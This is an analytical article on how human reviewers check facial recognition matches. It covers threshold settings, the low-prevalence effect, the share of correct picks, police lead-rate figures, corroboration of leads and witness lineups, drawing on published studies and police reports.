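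Edakoth and colleagues conclude that human review still removes most of these errors. Even in the highest interval, untrained volunteers caught about 80% of the algorithms' mistakes, and the researchers expect trained examiners to catch more. People and algorithms can rely on different features, so a person may notice a scar or a mark that the software did not use. The researchers also write in their discussion that detection rates fell by more than half, but their results show a fall from 91.5% to 79%, while the rate of false acceptances more than doubled.

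The volunteers also rejected a third of the same-person pairs. They tended to answer "different", perhaps because three-quarters of the pairs did show different people. That tendency would have helped them reach the 80% figure for catching false matches, but it also made them reject many true ones. The same-person pairs were unusually hard because the researchers had chosen the lowest-scoring ones that would pass even the strictest threshold.

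The choice of algorithm seemed to matter too. In the highest interval, volunteers accepted roughly 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% of those from another, based on rates calculated from the published measures. Edakoth and colleagues argue that agencies should consider how well people can catch an algorithm's mistakes when buying one. This is sensible, but each algorithm contributed only three different-person pairs to each interval, so one pair of look-alikes could account for much of the difference. Because some algorithms had pairs in common, the 21% figure for the highest interval is based on just nine pairs of faces, however many volunteers judged them.

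The experiment used single pairs instead of candidate lists, so its rates do not measure how often people would pick someone from a list of eight or 50. The researchers expect the same decline with lists, but they did not test it. They also chose the highest-scoring pairs in each interval, so a typical false match from the same interval would probably be easier to spot. In other ways, real searches may be harder, because a gallery of millions will often contain strangers who score above the one-in-a-million threshold, where the experiment stopped, and the photographs will often be worse.

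### Whether stricter thresholds backfire

Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings make reviewers less effective at catching the remaining errors. But a stricter threshold also leaves far fewer wrong matches to review, so it does not necessarily lead to more wrong matches after review.

If software makes nine million comparisons of different people, about the total across the study's four algorithms, a threshold of one in 1,000 lets through 9,000 wrong pairs. Of these, 8,100 fall in the lowest interval, 810 in the middle one and 81 in the highest, and the other nine score above the one-in-a-million threshold. At the volunteers' error rates of 8.5%, 10.4% and 21%, reviewers would wrongly accept about 690, 84 and 17 pairs from the three intervals. The study did not test pairs like the last nine, so the worst case is that reviewers accept them all.

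| Threshold | Wrong pairs that pass | Wrong pairs that reviewers accept | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 9,000 | about 800 | 9% |
| One in 10,000 | 900 | about 110 | 12% |
| One in 100,000 | 90 | about 26 | 29% |

Reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors at the strictest setting, but the number of wrong pairs they accept falls from about 800 to 26. These totals are probably too high, because the rates come from the hardest pairs in each interval. The direction of the change doesn't depend on the exact rates, because a stricter threshold only removes pairs from the reviewer's workload. If the reviewer judges the remaining pairs as before, the number of false acceptances cannot rise. The 81 pairs in the highest interval would also pass the looser thresholds, along with thousands of easier ones.

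Stricter thresholds could still do harm, because reviewers who know that the software seldom passes a wrong face may check its results less carefully. The volunteers never saw the algorithms' decisions, so the experiment could not detect this effect. Stricter thresholds also lose some true matches, although with these good photographs the four algorithms missed no more than 1% at any of the settings.

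A more likely problem is that an agency raises the threshold to search a larger gallery. An out-of-gallery search returns one stranger on average with 10,000 people in the gallery and a threshold of one in 10,000, and also with 100,000 people and a threshold of one in 100,000. The reviewer has the same number of false candidates to reject, but they are closer look-alikes in the larger gallery. At the volunteers' rates, the reviewer would accept about 12% of them in the smaller gallery and between 21% and 29% in the larger one, so false acceptances would roughly double even though the software returned false candidates at the same rate.

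## How rare matches change a reviewer's decisions

In most of the experiments described so far, the right person was on half of the lists. The share may be far smaller in casework. A passport reviewer who sees a real duplicate once every few days may judge faces differently from a participant in these experiments.

Psychologists call the tendency to overlook whichever kind of case is rare the low-prevalence effect. When true matches are rare, reviewers should therefore miss the right person more often and pick strangers from a smaller share of lists. Experiments with pairs of faces mostly support this when participants know that matches are rare. In one large experiment, participants did not know that matches were rare, and those of ordinary ability became more willing to accept a stranger as a match.

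### Rare targets in visual search

The effect is best known from visual search, in which people look for one kind of object among others. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also became much quicker to answer that there was no tool when tools were rare.

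When targets are rare, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, attribute both changes to a cautious strategy in which people who seldom see a target want more evidence before they report one. An airport screener using this strategy overlooks more knives but also stops fewer passengers for carrying harmless items.

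Many later experiments have found a shift in the same direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets were present about half of the time with searches in which they were present no more than 30% of the time. When targets were rare, people's decision criterion (the amount of evidence they required) became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity (d') did not change reliably. The shift was larger when the difference in prevalence was larger, and the researchers detected no difference between professionals and novices.

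The average shift is probably somewhat too high. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Still, Caruso and colleagues estimate that nearly all future studies of this kind would find a shift towards "absent".

Rarity can also affect how long people look. A leading account of visual search, which Caruso and colleagues describe, includes a second threshold, which determines when people give up. On a list of 50 faces, a reviewer who expects to find nobody might stop after the first ten. That reviewer would miss some matches but would also consider fewer foils, so stopping early should reduce false identifications too.

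### Why a stricter criterion makes sense

A reviewer who wants to make few mistakes should demand more resemblance when matches are rare, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the reviewer judges one pair of photographs at a time, and the impression of resemblance from each pair can be expressed as a number. For pairs of different people, these numbers form a bell curve centred on 0. For pairs of the same person, they form a curve of the same shape centred on 1.5, measured in standard deviations. The distance between the two centres, called d', is therefore 1.5.

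The curves overlap, so the reviewer will make some mistakes wherever the criterion lies. An ideal observer, who knows both curves and the share of pairs that match, answers "same person" whenever a match is more likely than not. If both kinds of error are equally costly and *p* is the share of pairs that match, the ideal criterion is:

d'/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/d'

When half of the pairs match, the second term is zero and the criterion is 0.75, midway between the two centres. When a tenth match, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 9. The second term is then the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.20, divided by 1.5. This gives 1.46 and raises the criterion to 2.21. When nine-tenths match, the second term is −1.46 and the criterion falls to −0.71.

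| Share of pairs that match | Ideal criterion | Non-matches accepted | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.71 | 76% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 2.21 | 1% | 76% |

The observer is equally good at telling faces apart in all three rows. The stricter criterion misses about three matches in four, but it keeps the total number of errors down. Among 1,000 pairs with 100 matches, it produces about 12 false acceptances and 76 misses, or 88 errors. Keeping the criterion at 0.75 would produce about 204 false acceptances and 23 misses, or 227 errors.

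This result assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, so rarity alone doesn't determine how strict a reviewer should be. A passport office might consider a missed fraud much worse than a false alarm that an examiner can clear in a few minutes. If a missed match were nine times as bad as a false acceptance, that would exactly offset having nine times as many non-matches, and the ideal criterion would return to 0.75.

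Matches are even rarer in lists, because most of the faces are foils. If half of all eight-face lists contain the target, only one face in 16 is the target. If all errors are equally bad, an ideal observer would pick the best candidate only if its degree of resemblance was more than eight times as likely for the target as for a foil. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, and with unrelated foils, this observer would falsely identify someone on about 12% of target-absent lists. That figure would not exceed about 15% for any value of d'.

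The students tested by White and colleagues made false identifications on roughly half of such lists. The assumptions are only approximate, because foils on a real list all resemble the same person. But the difference is large, which suggests that the students were too ready to choose somebody, as well as poor at telling the faces apart.

### When mismatches are the rare event

The best-known experiments on rarity and face matching imitate identity checks. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) showed participants a face beside an ID card and asked whether both pictures were of the same person. Mismatches were the rare event, whereas in a face search with few targets, matches are rare.

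Participants missed about twice the percentage of mismatches when mismatches were rare. Davis and colleagues report a rise from 20% to 45%, while *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* gives 25% when half of the pairs were mismatches and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Each missed mismatch is a false acceptance. The participants were shifting towards the row for 90% matching pairs in the calculation above, whereas a reviewer who rarely sees a match should shift the other way.

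The errors also persisted when Papesh and Goldinger warned participants after mistakes, told them to deliberate carefully or let them reconsider their answers, according to *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020). A second chance should have helped people who had merely answered in haste, so the results fit better with the idea that participants had changed how much difference they needed to see before rejecting a card.

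Weatherford and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first, 91 students judged 140 pairs, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were mismatches. As mismatches became more common, students got better at rejecting them and worse at accepting true matches. The criterion moved while d' stayed about the same, although a finer analysis of the students' confidence ratings found small differences in how well they told matches from mismatches. The group with 80% mismatches was in a similar position to a face search reviewer, and it erred toward rejecting pairs, as the ideal observer would.

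The photographs in that experiment were taken on the same day. In the other two, they were taken at least six months and at least a year apart, respectively, and the low-prevalence effect grew stronger. A plausible reason is that when people can look quite different from their own photographs, viewers can decide fewer cases from the faces alone and rely more on what they expect. Expectation may therefore also influence reviewers more when custody or passport photographs are old.

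Experience does not seem to protect people from the effects of rarity. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) compared people with at least a year of experience checking identity cards with people without that experience. In the first experiment, 24 professionals and 54 others each judged 100 pairs of a card and a still photograph of the cardholder, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches. Both groups wrongly accepted more fake cards when fakes were rare and wrongly rejected more genuine cards when genuine ones were rare. Two further experiments used a video instead of the photograph and also found no difference between professionals and others.

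The first experiment divided 24 professionals among three levels of prevalence, and about eight per level is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience. More importantly here, people who check faces for a living were more likely to miss a match when matches were rare.

Fingerprint comparison gives a similar result. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) asked 224 people, about half of them forensic science students, to judge 100 pairs of prints, and told them after each pair whether they had been right.

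| Share of pairs that match | Non-matches judged to match | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 29% |
| 90% | 70% | 13% |

The forensic students were as susceptible as the novices. Growns and colleagues summarise an earlier study that used the same fingerprints. Matches were rare for one group of novices in that study, and the errors shifted the other way.

These percentages are error rates per non-matching pair, and the total number of errors moved in the opposite direction. Of every 100 pairs, 50 were non-matches in the balanced condition and 10 when matches were common. Participants therefore made about 22 false matches per 100 pairs in the balanced condition but only seven when matches were common. When matches are rare, a stricter reviewer may err on a smaller share of the lists without a match and still make more false identifications overall, because there are more such lists.

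### When people know that matches are rare

Davis and colleagues provide the most useful evidence for face search because they tested rare matches and rare mismatches with large numbers of people. They also ran one experiment in which participants knew roughly how many pairs matched and another in which they did not.

The informed experiment had 841 participants who had scored above average on face recognition tests. It excluded "super-recognisers", roughly the top 2% of the population. Each participant judged 50 pairs of photographs, which varied in pose and lighting and were taken up to ten years apart. The instructions told participants whether most pairs matched, most did not, or the two kinds were about equally common. Some participants also had to rate the similarity of three facial features before each decision, but this did not change the effect of prevalence.

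| Share of pairs that match | Matches accepted | Non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 11% |
| 50% | 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 81% | 15% |

When matches were rare, participants missed more of them and accepted fewer strangers than in the balanced condition, and both differences were statistically significant. Sensitivity (d') was almost the same (2.23 against 2.21), so the change came from a stricter criterion for accepting a match. Making mismatches rare had no significant effect on either error rate compared with the balanced condition. In this experiment, the low-prevalence effect therefore appeared only when matches were rare, which is the condition that most resembles a face search.

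The change in false acceptances was small. At this level of sensitivity, an ideal observer would move the criterion by about 1 standard deviation between the balanced and rare-match conditions, but the participants moved theirs by only 0.21. They knew that most pairs did not match, but they did not know that the figure was 90%, so they could not calculate the ideal shift. Reviewers in a police force or passport office are unlikely to have exact figures either.

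A small shift toward caution does not offset the larger number of non-matches. If 900 of 1,000 pairs are non-matches, accepting 11% of them produces 99 false acceptances, compared with 70 from accepting 14% of 500. Participants became more careful about each stranger when matches were rare, but they would still accept more strangers in total, and strangers would make up a larger share of the faces they accepted.

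The experiment has some weaknesses. In the rare-match condition, each person saw only five matching pairs, so the 70% hit rate depends heavily on which five the researchers chose. Many of the other pairs also differed between conditions, although a pilot study had shown that they were equally hard on average. Davis and colleagues added the balanced condition later, at a peer reviewer's suggestion, using new volunteers from the same database. However, they randomly assigned the original volunteers to the rare-match and rare-mismatch conditions, and comparing those two conditions shows the same pattern.

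### When nobody tells them

The uninformed experiment compared 317 super-recognisers with 452 people of typical ability. Each participant judged 50 pairs in one of the same three conditions, but was not told what share of the pairs matched and received no feedback until the end.

The typical group's decisions shifted in the opposite direction from those of the informed participants. They mistook strangers for the same person least often when mismatches were rare, more often when the two kinds of pair were balanced, and most often when matches were rare. They also recognised a larger share of the true matches when these were rare than when they were common.

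The gap between the balanced and rare-match conditions was about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly six percentage points judging by the overall spread of scores. The group accepted 22% of non-matches on average. The super-recognisers' false acceptances did not differ between conditions. They may have noticed the imbalance and adjusted, or made too few mistakes for an effect to show, since about a tenth of them got every pair right.

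One explanation is that the participants expected half of the pairs to match. All of them had previously taken a face-matching test with equal numbers of matches and mismatches. Someone who expects an even split but has just answered "different" nine times in a row may start to doubt those answers and accept the next pair that looks at all alike.

Davis and colleagues reject this explanation because they think it implausible that an old test could create such a strong expectation in one experiment when a line of instructions removed it entirely in the other. Their objection is not very convincing, because a clear instruction should replace an assumption that people make for lack of better information. They prefer the explanation that people without information look equally hard for signs of a match and signs of a mismatch. That would explain why the usual effect disappeared, but not why it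 reversed.

Similar reversals occur in other tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out. When the experimenters gave feedback after each answer, people instead became stricter about what they included. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a paper on medical images, therefore says that rarity can bias decisions in either direction.

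The reversal does not always occur. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that rare targets made participants stricter when they received feedback. Without feedback, the effect reversed slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the searches that Caruso and colleagues combined, people tended to become stricter with or without feedback, but feedback after each trial increased the shift by about one standard deviation. They also report that a later face-matching experiment by Papesh, Heisick and Warner found the low-prevalence effect only when participants received feedback.

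Feedback appears to matter because people learn from it how common each kind of case is. The instructions in Davis and colleagues' second experiment gave participants the same information directly. Reviewers who rarely learn the outcome of their decisions must form their expectations another way. Caruso and colleagues caution that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how strong the low-prevalence effect is in jobs where feedback is scarce.

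The comparison between the two experiments is imperfect because the informed participants were better at recognising faces than the typical group in the uninformed experiment, and neither experiment varied the information given to people of the same ability. The difference in ability seems unlikely to reverse the effect, especially since the uninformed super-recognisers, who were better still, showed no sign of the stricter pattern in their false acceptances. Being sure would require an experiment that randomly assigns participants to be informed or uninformed.

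### No direct test with candidate lists

The published experiments on candidate lists from face searches all appear to have kept target prevalence fixed. The evidence about rare matches comes from studies of fingerprints, pairs of faces and other objects.

In the closest test, Boudry, Nador and Ramon (2024), in *Determinants of Face Recognition*, asked 60 volunteers to memorise six men and then look for them in a long series of three-face sets. In some phases, a memorised man appeared in half of the sets, and participants could answer that none of the three was familiar. In others, a memorised man appeared in every set. Participants picked the right man 57% of the time in the first kind of phase and 71% in the second.

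The result is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, but it provides little evidence about false identifications because the researchers analysed only hits. In the phases with a target in every set, any wrong pick was a misidentification, so those phases could not measure how often people choose someone when the target is absent. Their "low" prevalence was 50%, which other researchers use as the balanced condition. Participants also worked from memory, whereas a face search reviewer can keep looking back at the probe.

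A more serious problem is that the researchers removed the "none" option in the high-prevalence phases. A participant who recognised nobody had to guess, and a guess among three faces is right a third of the time. If all the failures in the mixed phases (43%) were "none" answers, guessing would turn a third of them into hits and raise the hit rate from 57% to 71%, which is the entire observed difference. Some of the failures were presumably wrong picks, so guessing may not explain all of it, but we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from a change of criterion and how much from the change in available answers.

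### What reviewers may do with real lists

Passport reviewers know that most applicants are honest, so they have good reason to expect few matches. If people who know that matches are rare become stricter on lists, as they do on pairs, these reviewers will make false identifications on fewer target-absent lists, and miss more duplicates, than they would in an experiment like White and colleagues', where half of the lists contained the target. This prediction has the most experimental support, from Davis and colleagues' informed participants, both Weatherford studies and the large literature on visual search.

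One result from the passport office is evidence against the idea that rare matches make reviewers lastingly stricter. White and colleagues tested facial reviewers whose job involves few matches, yet they picked wrong faces about as often as untrained participants. In the skin lesion study, a period of rare targets with feedback did make people stricter in the trials that followed. Passport reviewers may not have had enough feedback to form such a habit, or they may have dropped it once they saw how many matches the experiment contained. Either way, their behaviour in a balanced experiment does not show how strict they are at work.

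Reviewers would also have to become much stricter to make fewer wrong picks. If the target is on 2% of 1,000 lists instead of half of them, the number of target-absent lists rises from 500 to 980. A reviewer must then roughly halve the error rate on those lists just to keep the number of false identifications the same. In Davis and colleagues' informed experiment, the rate of false acceptances fell by only about a fifth when matches became rare, although matches were less rare than in this example and the task used single pairs instead of lists.

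Reviewers who believe that most searches succeed are likely to accept more non-matches. A reviewer's criterion depends on how common they think matches are, and this belief may be far from the truth. In the worked example, an observer who believes that 90% of pairs match accepts 76% of non-matches, even if matches are rare. Growns and colleagues found a change in this direction when matches were common, and typical participants in Davis and colleagues' uninformed experiment behaved as though they expected more matches than there were.

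Police reviewers may be particularly prone to misjudging how often the suspect is on the list, because their results do not tell them. Published accuracy figures could add to the confusion. Someone who reads that the British police algorithm returns over 99% of true matches might forget that this figure covers only people in the gallery, and conclude that 99% of searches succeed. Experiments on pairs of faces cannot show whether reviewers actually think this way.

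Pressure to produce a lead could keep reviewers choosing a candidate even if they know matches are rare. Suppose a supervisor complains about every missed suspect but rarely hears about wrong candidates, because detectives quietly discard them. The reviewer then has more reason to avoid a miss than a wrong choice. In the earlier calculation, counting a miss as nine times as bad as a wrong choice was enough to cancel the effect of matches being only a tenth of all pairs.

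The experimental support for this prediction is indirect. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated breast-screening task in which cancers were rare and experimenters gave participants exaggerated feedback about the cancers they had missed. Participants became too willing to report cancer, the reverse of the usual low-prevalence effect. In another experiment, false feedback that counted some correct "absent" answers as misses also made people more willing to report rare targets. Both manipulations changed what participants believed about their mistakes, but neither gave them a duty to find someone. The results do show that rarity need not make people cautious if feedback emphasizes their misses.

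## What a pick is worth when most searches have no match

When matches are rare, nearly all of a reviewer's picks can be wrong even if the reviewer makes no more mistakes per list than when matches are common. Few lists contain the target, so the reviewer has many more chances to pick a stranger than to pick the right person.

### The share of picks that are correct

Let *p* be target prevalence. On lists that contain the target, *h* is the hit rate and *m* is the misidentification rate. On lists without the target, *f* is the false identification rate.

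Of all the lists, a share *ph* then ends in a correct pick, *pm* in a misidentification and (1 − *p*)*f* in a false identification. The rest end in "none of these" and produce no name. The share of picks that are correct is therefore:

*ph* / (*ph* + *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that *h* is 50%, *m* is 20% and *f* is 50%. These values are illustrative, but not far from the performance of the passport reviewers White and colleagues tested. The table shows the results for 40,000 lists. Its last column is for a reviewer whose false identification rate is only 25%.

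| Target prevalence | Correct picks | Misidentifications | False identifications | Share of picks correct | Share correct if *f* is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 42% | 53% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 800 | 18,000 | 9.6% | 17% |
| 1 in 400 | 50 | 20 | 19,950 | 0.25% | 0.5% |

Halving *f* helps a lot, but at 10% prevalence about five picks in six are still wrong. For half of the picks to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 3.3% at that prevalence, and to about one false identification in every 1,330 target-absent lists at a prevalence of 1 in 400.

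At 10% prevalence, a reviewer's pick helps identify the target even though the share of picks that are correct (9.6%) is slightly lower than prevalence. If each list has eight faces, any one face has a 1.25% chance of being the target before review, so being picked makes a face nearly eight times as likely to be the right one. The pick is much less helpful for establishing whether the target is on the list at all. It raises that chance only from 10% to 13%, because the reviewer picks somebody almost as often when the target is absent.

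The table assumes that *h*, *m* and *f* stay the same as prevalence changes. Reviewers who know that matches are rare may become stricter, but then they will also find fewer targets. If *h* fell to 40%, *m* to 10% and *f* to 25%, about 15% of picks would be correct at 10% prevalence.

The assumption is least believable in the bottom row. A passport reviewer who checked 60 lists a day and picked somebody from half of them would refer about 30 applicants a day to the office's few examiners, and nearly all of those applicants would be honest. No office could sustain that, so reviewers must reject far more lists at work than they did in the experiment. The 0.25% therefore does not estimate how often the Australian office's suspicions are correct.

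### What determines prevalence

For a system that always returns a list, target prevalence is the chance that the person sought is enrolled in the gallery multiplied by the chance that the algorithm lists an enrolled person. If 10% of the people sought are enrolled and the algorithm lists 90% of those, prevalence is 9%. An algorithm that listed 99% would raise prevalence to 9.9% and, with the values above, the share of correct picks from 8.7% to 9.5%. Enrolling half of the people sought would raise both figures far more.

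In the test that the *Summary* describes, the algorithm used on the British police database returned over 99% of enrolled people. If it does nearly as well with real crime images, prevalence there depends almost entirely on how often the person sought is enrolled.

Not everyone the police have photographed is effectively enrolled in the gallery. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that a software fault had made a sizeable portion of Scottish custody images from 2019 to 2024 too small and too compressed to search. If police had photographed 30% of the suspects they searched for, but a third of the photographs were unusable, effective enrolment would be 20%. Police Scotland also deletes photographs of people who were arrested but not convicted, unless they have earlier convictions. This protects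 innocent people, but it also leaves some future suspects out of the gallery.

Calculations for passports usually start from the estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. White and colleagues took this figure from a BBC report of 20 March 2007 about British passports, so it was eight years old when they cited it and came from a different country from the one they studied. They note that their algorithm put the right person in the top eight about 90% of the time in a test on police mugshots. If it does as well on passport photographs, and half of the frauds involve someone who already has a photograph in the gallery, prevalence would be 1/400 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 1 in 890.

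When a threshold leaves some searches with no candidates, the chance that a returned list includes the target is the share of all searches that list the target divided by the share that return any candidates. In 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold on the national database to reduce demographic bias. According to documents cited by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, this cut the share of searches that returned potential matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs soon reversed the change.

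Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were true. If the software returned the target in 10% of searches at the old threshold and 8% at the new one, prevalence among reviewed lists would have risen from 18% to 57%. With the same *h*, *m* and *f* as before, every 100 searches would have produced about 5 correct and 25 wrong picks at the old threshold, and about 4 correct and 5 wrong picks at the new one. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because the strangers who pass a stricter threshold are closer look-alikes. A force that counted only its leads would have seen them fall by more than two-thirds, but would not have known that most of the lost leads were wrong.

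### Why a lead rate is not a prevalence

The lead rates that police forces publish mix correct picks with wrong ones:

lead rate = *p*(*h* + *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With the illustrative values, the lead rate is 52% when prevalence is 10% and 60% when prevalence is 50%. The lead rate would still be 50% if no target were ever on a list, so a force could report that half of its searches produced leads even if every lead was wrong.

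Published counts vary widely. The table combines the Scottish review's figures with those from Maryland's Montgomery County Police Department, in its *MCPD 2025 Facial Recognition Annual Data Report*, and the Detroit Police Department, in its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). The New Orleans figures come from a consultant's report to the city council, as described in Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023).

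| Police force | Period | Searches | Leads or matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police Scotland (UK national database) | April 2023 to March 2024 | 3,813 | 57 | 1.5% |
| Montgomery County | 2025 | 71 | 26 | 37% |
| Detroit | 1 October to 28 December 2025 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| New Orleans | October 2022 to June 2023 | 13 | 5 | 38% |

A false identification rate of 50% cannot apply to every kind of casework. If only 1.5% of the Scottish searches produced a lead, at most 1.5% produced a wrong one. Reviewers may have been much stricter than people in experiments, or the threshold may have left them with few lists to review.

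A low lead rate doesn't show that the leads are good, however. Suppose 10,000 searches produce 150 leads, and reviewers find half of the targets that appear on their lists. If 240 lists contained the target, 120 of the leads would be correct and 30 wrong. If only 60 did, 30 would be correct and 120 wrong, but the force would publish the same lead rate.

The share of searches that produce a lead also depends on how a lead is defined. Police Scotland recorded leads from 1.5% of its searches, while the police chiefs' documents give 56% or 14% for searches of the same national database. The larger figures probably include every search in which the software returned a candidate, and the Scottish figure probably includes only those in which a person thought a candidate was worth pursuing. Scotland's unsearchable photographs may also explain part of the gap.

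Differences in lead rates are hard to interpret even within one police force. In Montgomery County, a system that searches mugshots, driving licences and identity cards produced leads in 20 of 41 searches, compared with 6 of 30 for a system that searches only mugshots. The licence photographs probably made it more likely that the right person was enrolled, but they also gave the software many more strangers to choose from, and either effect could raise the lead rate. The two systems may also have received different kinds of cases.

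To find out how many leads are correct, a police force has to follow them up and record the results. New Orleans did this, and the consultant's report classed two of the five matches as bad. In a third case, a homicide, police arrested a different man and noted that the person matched had not been in the area. The other two cases were still open, so at most two of the five matches were correct. Five cases are far too few to give a general rate.

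Most forces do not seem to keep such records. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that Police Scotland had no data on how many matches were accurate or led to an arrest. A 2026 inspection found a similar problem across British policing. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that forces and other agencies make more than 300,000 search requests a year, but forces often lack the information to judge what the searches contribute to investigations.

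### If a pick is only a lead

Police forces respond that a pick is only a lead. In Britain, search results are intelligence, not evidence, and officers are supposed to find other support for a match before acting on it. If those checks clear the people reviewers wrongly picked, a low share of correct picks wastes some time but need not lead to an arrest.

The argument has some force. A name with a 10% chance of being right is much better than no name, and a detective who can check leads with little effort may be glad to check ten to find one suspect. Wilding and Boffey also report that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. However, nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match.

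Whether the checks are good enough depends on how much they can raise a low probability. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the police would be to find it if they had the right person than if they had the wrong one. At 10% prevalence in the first table, there are about 9.4 wrong picks for every correct one, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.4 would make a pick equally likely to be right or wrong. Raising the probability that the pick is correct to 95% would take a ratio of about 180, or about 7,600 for a pick made at a prevalence of 1 in 400.

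The next table applies some invented but plausible figures to a pick with a 9.6% chance of being correct.

| Further finding | Chance of finding it for the right person | Chance of finding it for a wrong person | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records place the person near the scene | 80% | 1% | 80 | 89% |
| The person lives in the same city | 90% | 30% | 3 | 24% |
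| A second reviewer agrees that the faces match | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 13% |
| The person has been arrested before | 100% | 100% | 1 | 9.6% |

Phone records are useful here because a stranger who happens to look like the suspect is unlikely to have been near the scene. But for the pick made at a prevalence of 1 in 400, the same records would raise the probability that it is correct to only about 17%.

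Everyone in a gallery of custody photographs has been arrested before, so an earlier arrest, though it may seem suspicious to a detective, does not distinguish the right person from the strangers on the list. A description that mentions only the suspect's sex, approximate age or face shape is also little help, because the software has already selected people who look like that and a wrong candidate will usually fit too.

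A second reviewer adds little for much the same reason. The first reviewer picked the stranger because the two faces look alike, and they will still look alike to the second reviewer. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the second reviewer saw the whole list of eight without knowing the first choice and the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. The second reviewer would then pick the right face 50% of the time, but any particular wrong face only about 6% of the time. That likelihood ratio of 8 would raise the probability that the pick is right from 9.6% to 46%. In practice, the most convincing look-alike on a list is likely to attract both reviewers, so their agreement will be weaker evidence than this.

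According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the state centre that runs New Orleans's face searches returns a match only if at least two trained examiners agree. If the centre followed that rule in the cases above, as it probably did, at least two examiners agreed on each of the bad matches.

A second look can be more useful when it includes new evidence, such as a sharper image of the suspect or another photograph of the candidate. A stranger may resemble the probe in one photograph because of the lighting or a similar expression, but may not in another. Bhatta and colleagues found a related clue in the software's rankings. In searches for white women with mugshot-quality probes, if another photograph of the top-ranked person came second, there was about an 85% chance that the person sought was in the gallery. That figure comes from a test with equal numbers of searches with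 and without the right person in the gallery. If only 10% of searches were for people in the gallery, the chance would be about 39%.

Some police rules treat certain kinds of support for a face search lead as too weak to justify an arrest. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, forbids officers to arrest someone based only on such a lead and a lineup identification. Its examples of other investigative methods include phone data and DNA. The draft also calls for other facial recognition investigators to review every possible match, but their agreement cannot replace evidence from outside the photographs.

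The defence also assumes that investigators know they have to look for such evidence, and in Britain some do not. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate that carried out the 2026 inspection, says that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches, and that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence, which it does not. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology, but this led to "inappropriate investigative action" in those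 cases.

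## From a wrong pick to a witness lineup and an arrest

A detective who gets a name from a face search may show a witness a photo lineup to seek support for the match. In the United States, a lineup commonly has one photograph of the suspect and five of fillers, people whom the police do not suspect. If the witness picks the suspect, the police may treat the choice as confirmation and apply for an arrest warrant.

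If the reviewer chose the wrong person from the candidate list, the lineup contains an innocent suspect and five innocent fillers. The culprit is absent from the lineup, so the witness should reject all six faces, even if the culprit was on the candidate list. If the culprit was not on that list, the reviewer should have rejected every candidate too.

### Why the witness is not an independent check

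A lineup is a useful test when the police suspect someone for reasons other than appearance. If a partial number plate leads them to an innocent man, he may fit the witness's description, but neither he nor the fillers will have any special resemblance to the culprit. In a six-person lineup, a witness who wrongly picks somebody should therefore pick him only about one time in six. The other five times, the witness picks a filler, and the police know the choice is wrong.

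A face search removes much of this protection because it puts the suspect in the lineup for looking like the culprit. Even if he is innocent, he will probably be the closest look-alike of the six and attract more than his share of wrong choices. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in a lawsuit over an arrest by Detroit police, argues that this makes such a lineup unfairly suggestive. It says that fillers chosen by hand "necessarily" look less like the culprit. That is a little too strong, since a detective could find an equally close look-alike, though rarely by accident.

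A witness who spent time with the culprit may still add evidence, because they may remember details that a security camera did not capture and notice that the suspect lacks them. How much a witness's choice adds depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent look-alike.

### Look-alikes in six-photo lineups

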